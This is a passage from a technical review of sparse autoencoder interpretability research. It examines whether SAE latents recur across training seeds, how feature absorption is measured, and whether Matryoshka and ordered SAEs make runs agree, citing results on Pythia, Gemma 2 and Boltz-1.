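A researcher can combine several runs and keep any latents that recur in nearly all of them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the decoder directions from several SAEs, discarding any direction whose cosine similarity with one already in the pool was 0.7 or more. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 directions with the highest reappearance probabilities and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

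The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. It did slightly better on two of four standard interpretability measures and slightly worse on the other two. An SAE that used the directions with the lowest probabilities instead did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training. Some of the reliable directions became less reproducible during the brief training, which suggests that directions specific to one run can still help reconstruction.

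Pooling selects latents that recur, but it does not determine their level of detail. In the three-child example, pooling would treat a latent for commas and one for both commas and question marks as duplicates and keep whichever came first, so the result could depend on the order of the runs. It could also keep both the absorbed and the separate version of a comma latent if their cosine similarity were below 0.7.

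### Frequency as a substitute for generality

The main argument that general concepts are more reproducible than specific ones is based on how often latents fire. A child concept can't occur more often than its parent, so if rare latents agree less across seeds, we would expect children to agree less than their parents. Song and colleagues grouped the latents of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by firing frequency and averaged the similarity between matched latents in each group.

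| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.742 | 0.295 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 | 0.087 |

The trend is clear, but the extreme values of 0.51 and 0.96 come from only 160 of about 16,000 latents. Among the rest, the group averages range from 0.74 to 0.89, and similarity varies more within each group than between groups. If the spreads are standard deviations, differences between the five groups account for roughly 6% of the total variation in similarity. Frequency could explain somewhat more than this, because each group covers about a 22-fold range of frequencies, but most of the variation must have other causes.

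Latents that fire more often may not always be more likely to have counterparts in other runs. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fire most often had counterparts in all eight other runs and that the rarest had none. Between these extremes, many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent found in every run. Selection ambiguity, as in the synthetic experiments with spare latents, might explain this, but Paulo and Belrose do not test it.

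Researchers could learn little about hierarchies from even a strong link between frequency and agreement unless they compared latents within the same family. "Comma" is a child concept but is far more common than "beetle", which is the parent of many species. Absorption also changes how often latents fire. A general punctuation latent that does not fire on commas and full stops might fire less often than the comma latent, so a ranking by frequency would put the child above the parent.

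The matching method may favour parent latents, because absorption changes the child latent's decoder direction but not the parent's. Rare latents also have fewer training examples, so they could differ between seeds because the SAE has learned them less well, regardless of their level in a hierarchy.

### Broad categories and protein motifs

The latents in a very small dictionary have to be general. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, trained an SAE with only 15 latents on Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a language model that reasons step by step before it answers. They averaged the model's activations over each sentence, and the SAE's latents correspond to broad types of reasoning step, such as applying a known formula or stating an intermediate result. Between pairs of runs from five seeds, an average of 93% of latents (14 out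 of 15) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the share for individual pairs ranged from 80% to 100%.

This fits the idea that general concepts recur, but the threshold may have been too easy to pass. Venhoff and colleagues also report that cosines between latents within the same SAE were consistently near 1.0 in the configurations they compared. If this was true of the SAE they tested, a latent could have passed the threshold even when paired with one for a different type of reasoning. Their sentence-level activations are also very different from the token-level activations in the other studies, so dictionary size may not be the only reason for the high agreement.

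The clearest comparison between kinds of concept comes from biology, where databases label many concepts. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents on Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins from their amino acids. In each of 21 layers, they took one run and found the latent that best detected each of 35 labelled concepts. They then used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to check whether two other runs both contained a match for each of these latents.

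| Kind of concept | Average F1 of the best latent | Share matched in both other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Local structure (helix, sheet or coil) | 0.67 | 16% |
| Annotations from the SwissProt database | 0.21 | 15% |

Latents for types of local structure were much less likely to recur than latents for amino acids, even though the structural types are much more common on average. Every position in a protein has one of three types of local structure and one of 20 amino acids. Runs may divide helices differently. For example, one run may learn a single latent for helices in general while another learns several for helices with particular amino acids, but Jedryszek and Crook do not test this. The low figure for database annotations is harder to interpret because even the best latents hardly track them, with an F1 of 0.21.

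A second analysis comes closer to comparing parents with children. Jedryszek and Crook took 141 latents from a lower-middle band of firing frequencies in one layer and asked a language model whether the examples on which each latent fired had something in common. Of the 17 latents that passed, seven responded to a particular amino acid in a wide range of contexts, though more strongly in some than in others. The other ten fired on their amino acid only in specific contexts, such as where it helps to bind zinc. These ten resemble child concepts, since a histidine that binds zinc is a special case of a histidine.

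Six of the seven general latents had an average decoder similarity of at least 0.5 with their matches in the other runs, but only three of the ten context-specific ones did. We would expect this if children were less reproducible than parents, and large differences in frequency are unlikely to explain it, because all 17 latents came from the same frequency band. The evidence is still weak, because the difference is at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.05) and Jedryszek and Crook chose the frequency band after an earlier comparison had found no effect. They also defined the two groups after examining the same set of latents.

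They also looked for a shared region like the one in GPT-2. They selected five latents for specific motifs, four for zinc binding and one for a histidine in a sequence of three amino acids. The similarity between each latent and its match was between 0.21 and 0.41. For each latent, they took a group of up to eight latents that tend to fire with it and measured how much the spaces spanned by these groups overlapped across runs. The overlap was 0.13, compared with 0.36 for latents that track amino-acid identity, so the runs did not appear to divide a small shared space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found overlap by combining all the unstable latents in a run, which covers a much larger region. Together, the results suggest that runs can share a large region without sharing the space for any one family of concepts.

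## Whether absorption differs from run to run

Absorption can make two dictionaries differ only if the two runs absorb different concepts. If the "starts with S" latent missed the same words in every run, absorption would make all the dictionaries misleading in the same way. Finding out whether absorption varies with the seed therefore requires comparing what each run absorbs, but most studies measure only how much absorption an SAE has.

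### The first-letter task

To measure absorption, researchers need a parent concept whose cases they can list in full. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave the language model prompts that listed examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word, then recorded the model's activation at that word. They used these activations to train a linear probe for each letter. Each probe is a simple classifier that finds a direction for a concept such as "starts with S". The probes do not depend on any SAE, so they can serve as a reference for every SAE.

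The measurement has four steps:

1. Find the letter's main latents. The researchers begin with the latent that best predicts the letter and add another if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. Ordinary splitting, such as separate latents for "l" and "L", therefore does not count as absorption.
2. List the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires.
3. For each of these words, estimate how much switching off each latent would reduce the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25.
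4. Count an absorption if one latent's effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and its decoder direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The "short" example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and an average of 59 active per token. Its "starts with S" latent is a fairly good classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81. On the word "short", switching off the "short" latent had an effect above 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. Yet the "short" latent's cosine with the probe was only 0.12.

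Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents, but showed no obvious pattern across layers. They consider their measured rate an underestimate, because it ignores cases where the main latent still fires weakly or several latents share the parent's direction. Their method stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then copied the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off a latent at the word itself has little effect.

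### A measure that works in every layer

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, kept the first step but replaced the other three with a calculation that does not require the main latents to be silent. Let $\mathbf{p}$ be the probe direction, and let latent $i$ fire with strength $a_i$ and have decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Its contribution to the probe direction is $a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{p}$. If the main latents together contribute less than the activation itself contains, the word's absorption score is

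$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}{\sum_{i \in \text{other}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p} \;+\; \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}}$$

where "other" means the remaining latents with a positive contribution. Otherwise the score is zero. Averaging over all the test words that the probe classifies correctly gives the SAE's score.

For example, suppose the activation at "short" has a component of 10 along the probe. The main latent supplies 2 of this and other latents supply 7, so the score is 7/(2 + 7), or about 0.78. The original method would record no absorption, because the main latent still fires.

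The newer score detects partial absorption but doesn't show which latent is responsible. Its published settings set no minimum cosine and no limit on the number of contributing latents, so many small, accidental contributions can count as much as one large contribution from a word-specific latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a stricter version, with at most three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. It reports full absorption separately, requiring the main latents to be inactive and a single latent to account for at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. *Feature Hedging* (2025) distinguishes the benchmark's absorption score from its "absorption fraction", which detects partial absorption, and from its count of split latents. The "absorption scores" in two papers may therefore measure different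 things.

### Rates, words and latents

Two runs can differ in how many words they absorb, which words those are, and which latents absorb them. Suppose a test has 200 words beginning with "S" and each of two runs absorbs 20 of them. The absorption rate is 10% in both, but the runs could have all 20 words in common or none. If each run absorbed words at random, we would expect them to share two. Even if both absorbed "short", one might use a latent for that word and the other a latent for sizes in general.

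*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* repeats its GPT-2 measurements with three seeds, but only for the overall rates. None of the absorption studies discussed here lists the absorbed words, or the latents that absorb them, for more than one seed.

Much of the evidence for absorption comes from a single seed. Chanin and colleagues relied mainly on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Chanin and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, but they don't report comparing seeds.

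The benchmark depends less on Gemma Scope, which Karvonen and colleagues used only for an additional comparison of widths. They trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, varying the type of SAE, the width and the sparsity while keeping everything else fixed. They report no repeats with other seeds. Together, these studies make it very unlikely that absorption occurs only because of Gemma Scope's seed, but they do not show how it varies between seeds.

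Chanin and colleagues report that the letters affected by absorption vary widely between Gemma Scope SAEs. These SAEs share a seed, so the variation must come from differences in layer, width or sparsity. If such differences change which letters are affected, a new seed could plausibly do the same.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives some support for the idea that absorption differs from run to run. In its synthetic-data experiments with ten seeds, the choice of seed could substantially affect how well a single latent captured a concept, as measured by F1. But false alarms or missed cases can lower F1, so we can't attribute the differences to absorption.

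A small difference in absorption rates between two runs might also be measurement noise. Chanin estimated this kind of noise for other benchmark scores by evaluating the same SAE five times. Two single scores for the accuracy of a one-latent probe had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Chanin left absorption out because it diagnoses a specific failure and is not a general measure of quality. However, the absorption measure selects its main latents using similar probes and a threshold of 0.03 in F1, so borderline latents could pass in one evaluation and fail in the next.

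### Whether absorption and disagreement rise together

In a blog post, EleutherAI presents absorption as a likely cause of disagreement between seeds. The two runs it compared shared only 53% of their latents, which it calls consistent with earlier work on splitting and absorption. Researchers had already broken latents down into simpler parts, which suggests that the choice of latents is somewhat arbitrary. Wider SAEs also show more absorption and less overlap between seeds.

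Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption is probably not the main cause of disagreement between seeds, because changes in training affect the two differently. The table compares the trends.

| Change | Disagreement between seeds | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| More active latents | Rises | Falls |
| More training | Falls | Does not consistently fall |
| More latents | Usually rises | Rises in most types of SAE |

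The argument in the first row depends on what Paulo and Belrose mean by "sparsity" when they write that "absorption increases when sparsity is decreased". They must mean the number of active latents, because the benchmark they cite shows less absorption when more latents are active, and Chanin and colleagues found the same. Their argument therefore holds, since allowing more active latents reduces absorption but increases disagreement. Under the usual meaning, lower sparsity would mean more active latents, so absorption and disagreement would rise together, which would support absorption as the cause.

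The evidence on training is less direct. Paulo and Belrose say that absorption increases as training continues, again citing the benchmark. Karvonen and colleagues found that many of their scores were close to their final values after 50 million of 500 million tokens, but they don't mention absorption specifically when they discuss training.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched each one's latents with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched closely rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Absorption did not systematically fall with more data, and SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference.

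This comparison varies the amount of data, and Ghosh and colleagues do not present it as a test of seeds, but it shows that agreement can increase considerably without a consistent fall in absorption. Their theory also allows this. They prove that as the total amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will learn the same latents as one trained on all of it, provided, among other conditions, that every optimal dictionary has the same latents. Those latents need not be free of absorption. If the best dictionary had absorbed "short", more data would lead both SAEs to absorb it.

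Only the trend with width is consistent with absorption being the cause, and it has other possible explanations. For example, a wider dictionary has more rare latents, which tend to match less closely across seeds.

The trends are evidence against absorption as the main source of disagreement, but they don't rule it out as a smaller one. Allowing more active latents could reduce the disagreement caused by absorption while increasing another kind by a larger amount. The absorption rate also doesn't reliably indicate how much runs differ in what they absorb. If each run absorbed every word independently with probability $a$, two runs would differ on a fraction $2a(1-a)$ of the words. This is 18% when $a$ is 0.1, 50% when it is 0.5, and 18% again when it is 0.9, because both runs would then absorb most of the same words.

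Paulo and Belrose also found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, even though the runs disagreed about most of their latents. This would be stronger evidence than the trends if the absorption measure were reliable for those SAEs. But they trained the SAEs on MLP outputs, and they caution that the measure had mostly been used on the residual stream, so it might miss absorption elsewhere.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) reports absorption scores for both the MLP and the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The benchmark can therefore score MLP SAEs, but it may not be equally sensitive there. An MLP's output is only what one component adds to the residual stream, so it may contain little information about a word's first letter if earlier layers have already added that information.

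Paulo and Belrose's main experiments also used a small model, Pythia-160M, so their failure to find absorption there is weak evidence that it was absent. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma 2 2B, including for absorption, and suggest that small models represent concepts such as spelling less robustly.

### How much absorption changes a match

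Absorption may also be too weak to turn many latents into orphans. In the "short" example, the parent's part is only about a fifth as strong as the child's, so absorption hardly changes the latent's decoder direction. The example seems typical, since Chanin and colleagues report that most absorbing latents have a cosine between 0.05 and 0.15 with the probe.

A word can have several parents, so a latent might absorb more than one. As a rough calculation, suppose a latent in one run has absorbed $n$ unrelated parents, each a fifth as strong as the child, while its counterpart in another run has absorbed none. Their decoder cosine is

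$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.04\,n}}$$

It falls below 0.7 only when $n$ reaches 27. Few words are likely to have that many parents, all absorbed in one run and none in the other.

The general latent is more likely to go unmatched between runs, because its encoder has to suppress it on every exception. At "short", the child's part is five times as strong as the parent's, so subtracting a fifth of the child direction from the encoder weights is enough to suppress the latent. If the general latents in two runs each have $m$ exceptions, with none in common, their encoder cosine is $1/(1 + 0.04\,m)$. With 11 exceptions each, the cosine is 0.69, and both latents would count as orphans under Paulo and Belrose's rule even though their decoder directions are identical.

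These calculations assume that all the directions are orthogonal and ignore biases. They suggest that absorption of the kind seen in the first-letter task could make general latents fail to match, but not most specific ones. Each general latent has many children, so general latents should be a minority, and this effect could hardly explain the 58% of latents that Paulo and Belrose's runs on Pythia did not share.

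However, first letters may be unusually weak parents, because the model probably relies more on a word's meaning than on its first letter. The parent direction could be stronger in a family such as "mammal" and "pig", and absorption would then change the latents more. Absorption also leaves room for another latent to be active, which may indirectly change what the rest of the dictionary learns.

### L1 SAEs, which absorb more but agree more

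L1 SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs in the GPT-2 comparisons by Gerasimov and colleagues and by Paulo and Belrose, yet standard L1 SAEs had the worst absorption scores of the seven types that Karvonen and colleagues tested on Gemma 2 2B. If absorption caused most of the disagreement between seeds, we might expect L1 SAEs to be the least consistent, because every small step towards absorption lowers the L1 penalty.

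A simple explanation is that L1 runs absorb mostly the same concepts. The evidence is indirect because the agreement and absorption results come from different language models. Song and colleagues also found less agreement between L1 SAEs than between TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. Comparing decoders would barely reveal whether two runs had absorbed different words. Paulo and Belrose's rule offers somewhat better evidence because it also compares encoders, so general latents with many exceptions that differ between runs should fail to match.

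Splitting may explain more of the difference between TopK and L1 SAEs than absorption does. EleutherAI cites an earlier version of the benchmark as showing more splitting in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs than in L1 SAEs. If so, L1 SAEs split less even though they absorb more. TopK runs might then disagree because they split concepts differently, but nobody appears to have compared their splits across seeds.

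The training incentive to absorb also differs between the two types, which might make absorption less consistent in TopK SAEs. This is only a hypothesis, but a toy experiment by Chanin and colleagues shows how it could work. They trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 concepts, limited to an average of two active latents per input. The parent concept occurred on 40% of inputs, and its child on 60% of those. The other ten concepts each occurred on 15% of inputs. Giving each concept its own latent would exceed the limit, with an average of 2.14 active. The SAE instead learned to absorb the child, which reduces the average to 1.90 and allows it to reconstruct every input.

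Now suppose there are two such families and only six unrelated concepts. With a separate latent for each concept, an average of 2.18 latents would be active. Absorbing either child reduces this to 1.94, which is within the limit, so absorbing the other child has no further benefit. One run could absorb the first child and another run the second, and both would reconstruct the data perfectly. An L1 SAE would lower its penalty further by absorbing both, so its best solution is the same for every seed.

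If the hypothesis is right, L1 runs should share most of their absorbed words, and TopK runs should share fewer. TopK runs should also agree more when more latents can be active, because absorption is then less necessary. But Paulo and Belrose found less agreement in that case, so absorption is unlikely to be the main reason TopK runs disagree, even if the hypothesis is right.

### Latents made from other latents

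A word latent may combine several concepts besides its first letter. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work on meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a language model's activations. A meta-SAE can break a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The last part is a first-letter direction within a word latent, as in the "short" example.

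Two runs could therefore combine the same parts into different latents. One might have a latent for "Einstein" that includes "physicist", while the other has a separate latent for physicists that fires alongside a narrower "Einstein" latent. Paulo and Belrose suggest a similar view in their conclusion, where they describe searching for features as looking for useful ways to divide activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further.

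A meta-SAE trained on one dictionary can't show that the dictionary's latents are combinations of another run's latents. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, so its latents could depend on its seed and could themselves show splitting or absorption. Li's experiments on vision models tested combinations across seeds more directly, by replacing a latent from one run with a weighted sum of latents from another. This worked for only a few of the latents that had no adequate single match.

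## Whether nested and ordered dictionaries make runs agree

Preventing differences in granularity during training may be easier than reconciling finished dictionaries. Matryoshka SAEs change the training objective so that general latents have to stay general. Bussmann and colleagues designed them to reduce splitting and absorption, not to make seeds agree. But if every run kept its general latents, the runs might also agree more in their level of detail.

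### How nesting protects a general latent

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries of increasing size, and each one consists of the first latents of the next. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of sizes, and let $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ be the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

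The last term, a standard one, revives latents that have stopped firing. Latents in the smallest dictionary contribute to every reconstruction, while the last latents contribute only to the one that uses the full dictionary.

The punctuation example shows why the first latents tend to be general. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent, and commas, full stops and question marks are equally common. If the latent fires only on commas, the dictionary misses the other two marks, and the mean squared error is $\tfrac{4}{3}$. A latent that fires on all three marks, with the direction $\mathbf{p} + \tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{q})$, halves the error to $\tfrac{2}{3}$. The best first latent is therefore general, although it points along the average of the three marks rather than exactly along $\mathbf{p}$.

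Now suppose the small dictionary has a general latent with the direction $\mathbf{p}$, and only the larger dictionary has a comma latent. If the comma latent has the direction $\mathbf{c}$, the small dictionary reconstructs $\mathbf{p}$ at a comma but misses $\mathbf{c}$, so its squared error is 1. If the comma latent absorbs the parent direction and the general latent does not activate at commas, the small dictionary reconstructs nothing there, and its squared error is 2. The larger dictionary reconstructs the comma exactly in both cases. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the loss at every comma.

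The loss includes this extra penalty once for each dictionary that contains the general latent but not the comma latent. With five nested dictionaries, the total penalty is 4 if the general latent is in the smallest and the comma latent appears only in the largest. If both latents first appear in the same dictionary, the total penalty is zero, so nesting does nothing to prevent absorption between them.

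With an L1 penalty, some incentive remains even when the two latents are in different groups. In the family of SAEs that Chanin and colleagues used for their proof, $\delta$ measures the degree of absorption. The small dictionary's error at a comma is $1 + \delta^2$, which hardly rises for small $\delta$, while the L1 penalty falls in proportion to $\delta$. A little absorption therefore still lowers the loss. With a penalty weight of 0.1 on the full dictionary's activations and directions of length one, the best value along this path is about 0.05, compared with 1 without nesting. (This ignores the general weakening of activations that an L1 penalty also causes.)

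### Less absorption within one run

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data in which the concepts form a tree and a child can occur only with its parent. They trained a standard L1 SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents, on 20-dimensional activations. For the Matryoshka SAE, they drew ten dictionary sizes at random for each batch and always included the full dictionary.

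In the standard SAE, parent latents stopped firing when their children's latents fired, and parent and child directions overlapped strongly. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parent latents kept firing whichever child was present. Its latents closely matched the true directions, though some overlapped slightly. The L1 calculation above predicts a small overlap between parent and child, but these overlaps could have other causes.

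The method also worked on the language model trained on children's stories. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its latent for female names still fired on both.

Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. The nested dictionaries had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The table compares a Matryoshka SAE with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, both with an average of 40 active latents per token.

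| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on the first-letter task | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed the activations slightly less well and took about 50% longer to train, but its first-letter latents had far fewer exceptions and were less often split.

### What agreement between runs could mean

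These experiments compare types of SAE, so they don't show whether two Matryoshka SAEs trained from different seeds would agree. Agreement about a concept family could mean several things:

- Both runs have latents for the same concepts.
- Both runs represent the family at the same level, for example with a general latent that fires on all of its cases.
- Both runs have separate latents for the same children.

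Nesting should help most in making runs agree on the level of detail. Suppose the three equally common punctuation marks are now represented by two latents that can both be active at once, with only the first in the small dictionary and both in the full one. The first latent should fire on all three marks in every run, and the second can then correct the reconstruction of one mark. The data don't determine which mark this is, so one run may have a comma latent and another a question-mark latent. The runs would then share a general punctuation latent but differ in which mark also has its own.

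A low absorption rate limits how much two runs can differ in which words they absorb. If each run absorbs 5% of words, they can differ on at most 10% of words, compared with up to 98% if each absorbs 49%. But two runs with no absorption could still differ in which words have their own latents.

### Matryoshka SAEs across seeds

Song and colleagues included Matryoshka BatchTopK SAEs in their comparison of seeds. The table gives the PW-MCC, the average similarity of matched latents, for all seven SAE types on two language models. Gated SAEs use separate computations for whether a latent fires and how strongly it fires, and P-Anneal SAEs gradually change the sparsity penalty during training.

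| SAE type | Pythia-160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.818 | 0.790 |
| BatchTopK | 0.766 | 0.740 |
| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| P-Anneal | 0.611 | 0.573 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| Standard L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

Matryoshka SAEs came fourth on Pythia and fifth on Gemma. The most informative comparison is with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, which choose their active latents in the same way. For both types, agreement was highest with 20 active latents per token on Pythia and 80 on Gemma. At these settings, agreement was lower for Matryoshka SAEs, by 0.14 on Pythia and 0.16 on Gemma. The Gemma figures come from only two seeds, but the difference is similar on both models.

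These results are evidence against the idea that nesting makes whole dictionaries agree, but they don't show that the runs disagree more about levels of detail. PW-MCC may even penalise a dictionary for avoiding absorption. Suppose the best pairing matches a comma latent in one run with a full-stop latent in the other. If each latent combines its child direction with an equally strong parent direction, their cosine similarity is 0.5. If a separate general latent represents the parent, their similarity is 0. The runs disagree about the children in both cases, but the dictionary with absorption gets a higher score.

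Such pairs would have to make up 28% to 31% of all pairs to explain the whole difference, so they probably explain only part of it. Bussmann and colleagues report that latents within a Matryoshka SAE are less similar to one another than latents within other types of SAE. Poor matches between two Matryoshka runs may therefore score lower than equally poor matches between two ordinary runs.

The most general latents are also so few that even perfect agreement among them would hardly change the average over all latents. In the SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma, the smallest dictionary contained about 3% of the latents, while 53% appeared only in the full dictionary. To test whether nesting makes general latents more consistent, researchers would have to score each group of latents separately.

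### Putting every latent in order

A Matryoshka SAE can learn the latents within a group in any order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this freedom by treating every latent as the end of its own nested dictionary. For an SAE with $d$ latents, the loss of their ordered SAE is

$$L = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p(\ell)\,\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\ell \rVert_2^2$$

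where $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the reconstruction from the first $\ell$ latents. The idea comes from nested dropout, an earlier method that makes a linear autoencoder learn the directions of greatest variance in descending order.

Wang and colleagues offer a theorem that an ordered SAE can recover the true dictionary, including its order. It assumes that each activation combines at most $k$ true directions with non-negative strengths, that the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition, and that the directions are numbered from the most to the least frequent. The proof has three steps:

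1. Any solution that minimises the ordered loss also minimises the reconstruction error of the full dictionary.
2. The spark condition means that the full dictionary must match the true one, up to order and scaling.
3. Only one order is consistent with the frequencies.

The last step fails if two concepts are equally frequent, which the theorem's assumptions allow. For example, if commas and full stops are equally common, swapping their latents leaves the frequency order unchanged. If they are also equally strong and otherwise interchangeable, the swap doesn't change the loss either, so which comes first can depend on the seed. This is harmless when the dictionary has room for both, since the runs still learn the same latents, but when there is room for only one, different runs can learn different children.

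The loss depends on how strongly concepts occur as well as how often. Suppose one concept occurs on 50% of inputs with strength 1 and another on 10% with strength 3, never together, and their directions are orthogonal. If the first latent represents the common concept, it leaves an average squared error of 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it represents the rarer one. The ordered loss therefore puts the rarer concept first, contrary to the theorem. Different seeds can still agree, because the data determine the order.

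For a concept hierarchy, the second step is the main problem. A separate parent-child pair and an absorbed pair can both satisfy the spark condition and reconstruct the data exactly, as in the earlier example with $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}, \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{w}\}$. The theorem doesn't apply here, but the ordered loss can still favour the separate pair, for the same reason nesting does. A parent is at least as common as its child, so ordering by frequency also puts the parent first, unless the two always occur together.

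Even then, the best solution isn't exactly $\{\mathbf{p}, \mathbf{c}\}$. In an example where the parent occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with its child on 10%, and the two prefixes have equal weight, tilting the first latent about 9 degrees from $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\mathbf{c}$ lowers the total loss. The tilt improves the first reconstruction of commas by more than it worsens that of other marks. The full dictionary no longer reconstructs the data exactly, so the first step of the proof fails as well. The tilt is the same for every seed and leaves the first latent with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 to $\mathbf{p}$, so it would barely affect matching.

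### Ordered SAEs on synthetic data

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 80-dimensional activations built from 100 random directions, with five present at a time. Some concepts were much more common than others, but none depended on another, so the data contained no hierarchy. They trained SAEs with 100 latents from ten seeds. Their agreement score is PW-MCC, but it keeps the sign of each similarity. The order score is the rank correlation between the learned and true orders.

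| SAE type | Agreement between runs | Recovery of true directions | Order score | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed sizes | 0.538 | 0.502 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random sizes | 0.531 | 0.480 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

Runs from different seeds agreed slightly less for both kinds of Matryoshka SAE than for the ordinary SAE, as on real language models. They agreed most for the ordered SAE.

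The ordered SAE improved recovery more than agreement. Its agreement of 0.664 is close to 0.663, the square of its recovery, which is roughly what we would expect if each run's errors were independent. For each of the other three types, runs agreed with each other more than with the true directions, so they must have shared some errors. Agreement can therefore be a poor guide to correctness even without a hierarchy.

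It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the ordering itself. The ordered SAE had the lowest reconstruction error, even though it was also trained to reconstruct from all the shorter prefixes. The ordinary SAE optimises only the full reconstruction, so it could do at least as well, and its higher error suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. Wang and colleagues also used a schedule that freezes latents one at a time once the earlier ones have settled, and found that it improves both agreement and order.

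The result surprised them, so they ran a second test adapted from Song and colleagues, with 32 concepts in 16 dimensions, three active concepts per input and five seeds. When the concepts were almost equally common, ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all had agreement of about 0.9, so the ordered SAE no longer had the advantage it showed in the first test. It still learned the concepts in a more consistent order, but its reconstruction error was higher.

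### Ordered SAEs on language models

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma 2 2B from nine seeds and compared ordered SAEs with the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE. The ordered SAEs reconstructed slightly less well, so the team compared versions with similar loss. They then measured agreement over prefixes of the latents, increasing the prefix length each time.

The ordered SAEs agreed more on the early latents but less over the whole dictionary. Their advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with random sizes disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. The order of their latents was much more consistent, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.8 between seeds. For Matryoshka SAEs with fixed sizes, the correlation was close to zero among the first 128 latents, which form a single group, and about 0.5 beyond that.

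The ordered SAEs had a smaller advantage on Pythia-70M. Up to about the first 128 latents, they agreed more than Matryoshka SAEs with random sizes, but not beyond that. They agreed less than Matryoshka SAEs with fixed sizes.

Training may have had little effect on the late latents. The latent in position 3,000 contributes only to reconstructions that use at least 3,000 latents, so it gets a weaker training signal than an early one. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this when they trained ordered SAEs from the same seed on two different datasets. The latents came out in almost the same order, and their average similarity was 0.8, much higher than with different seeds. The later latents had also changed very little from their initial weights. Latents that barely move from their starting directions will match across runs only if the runs share a seed.

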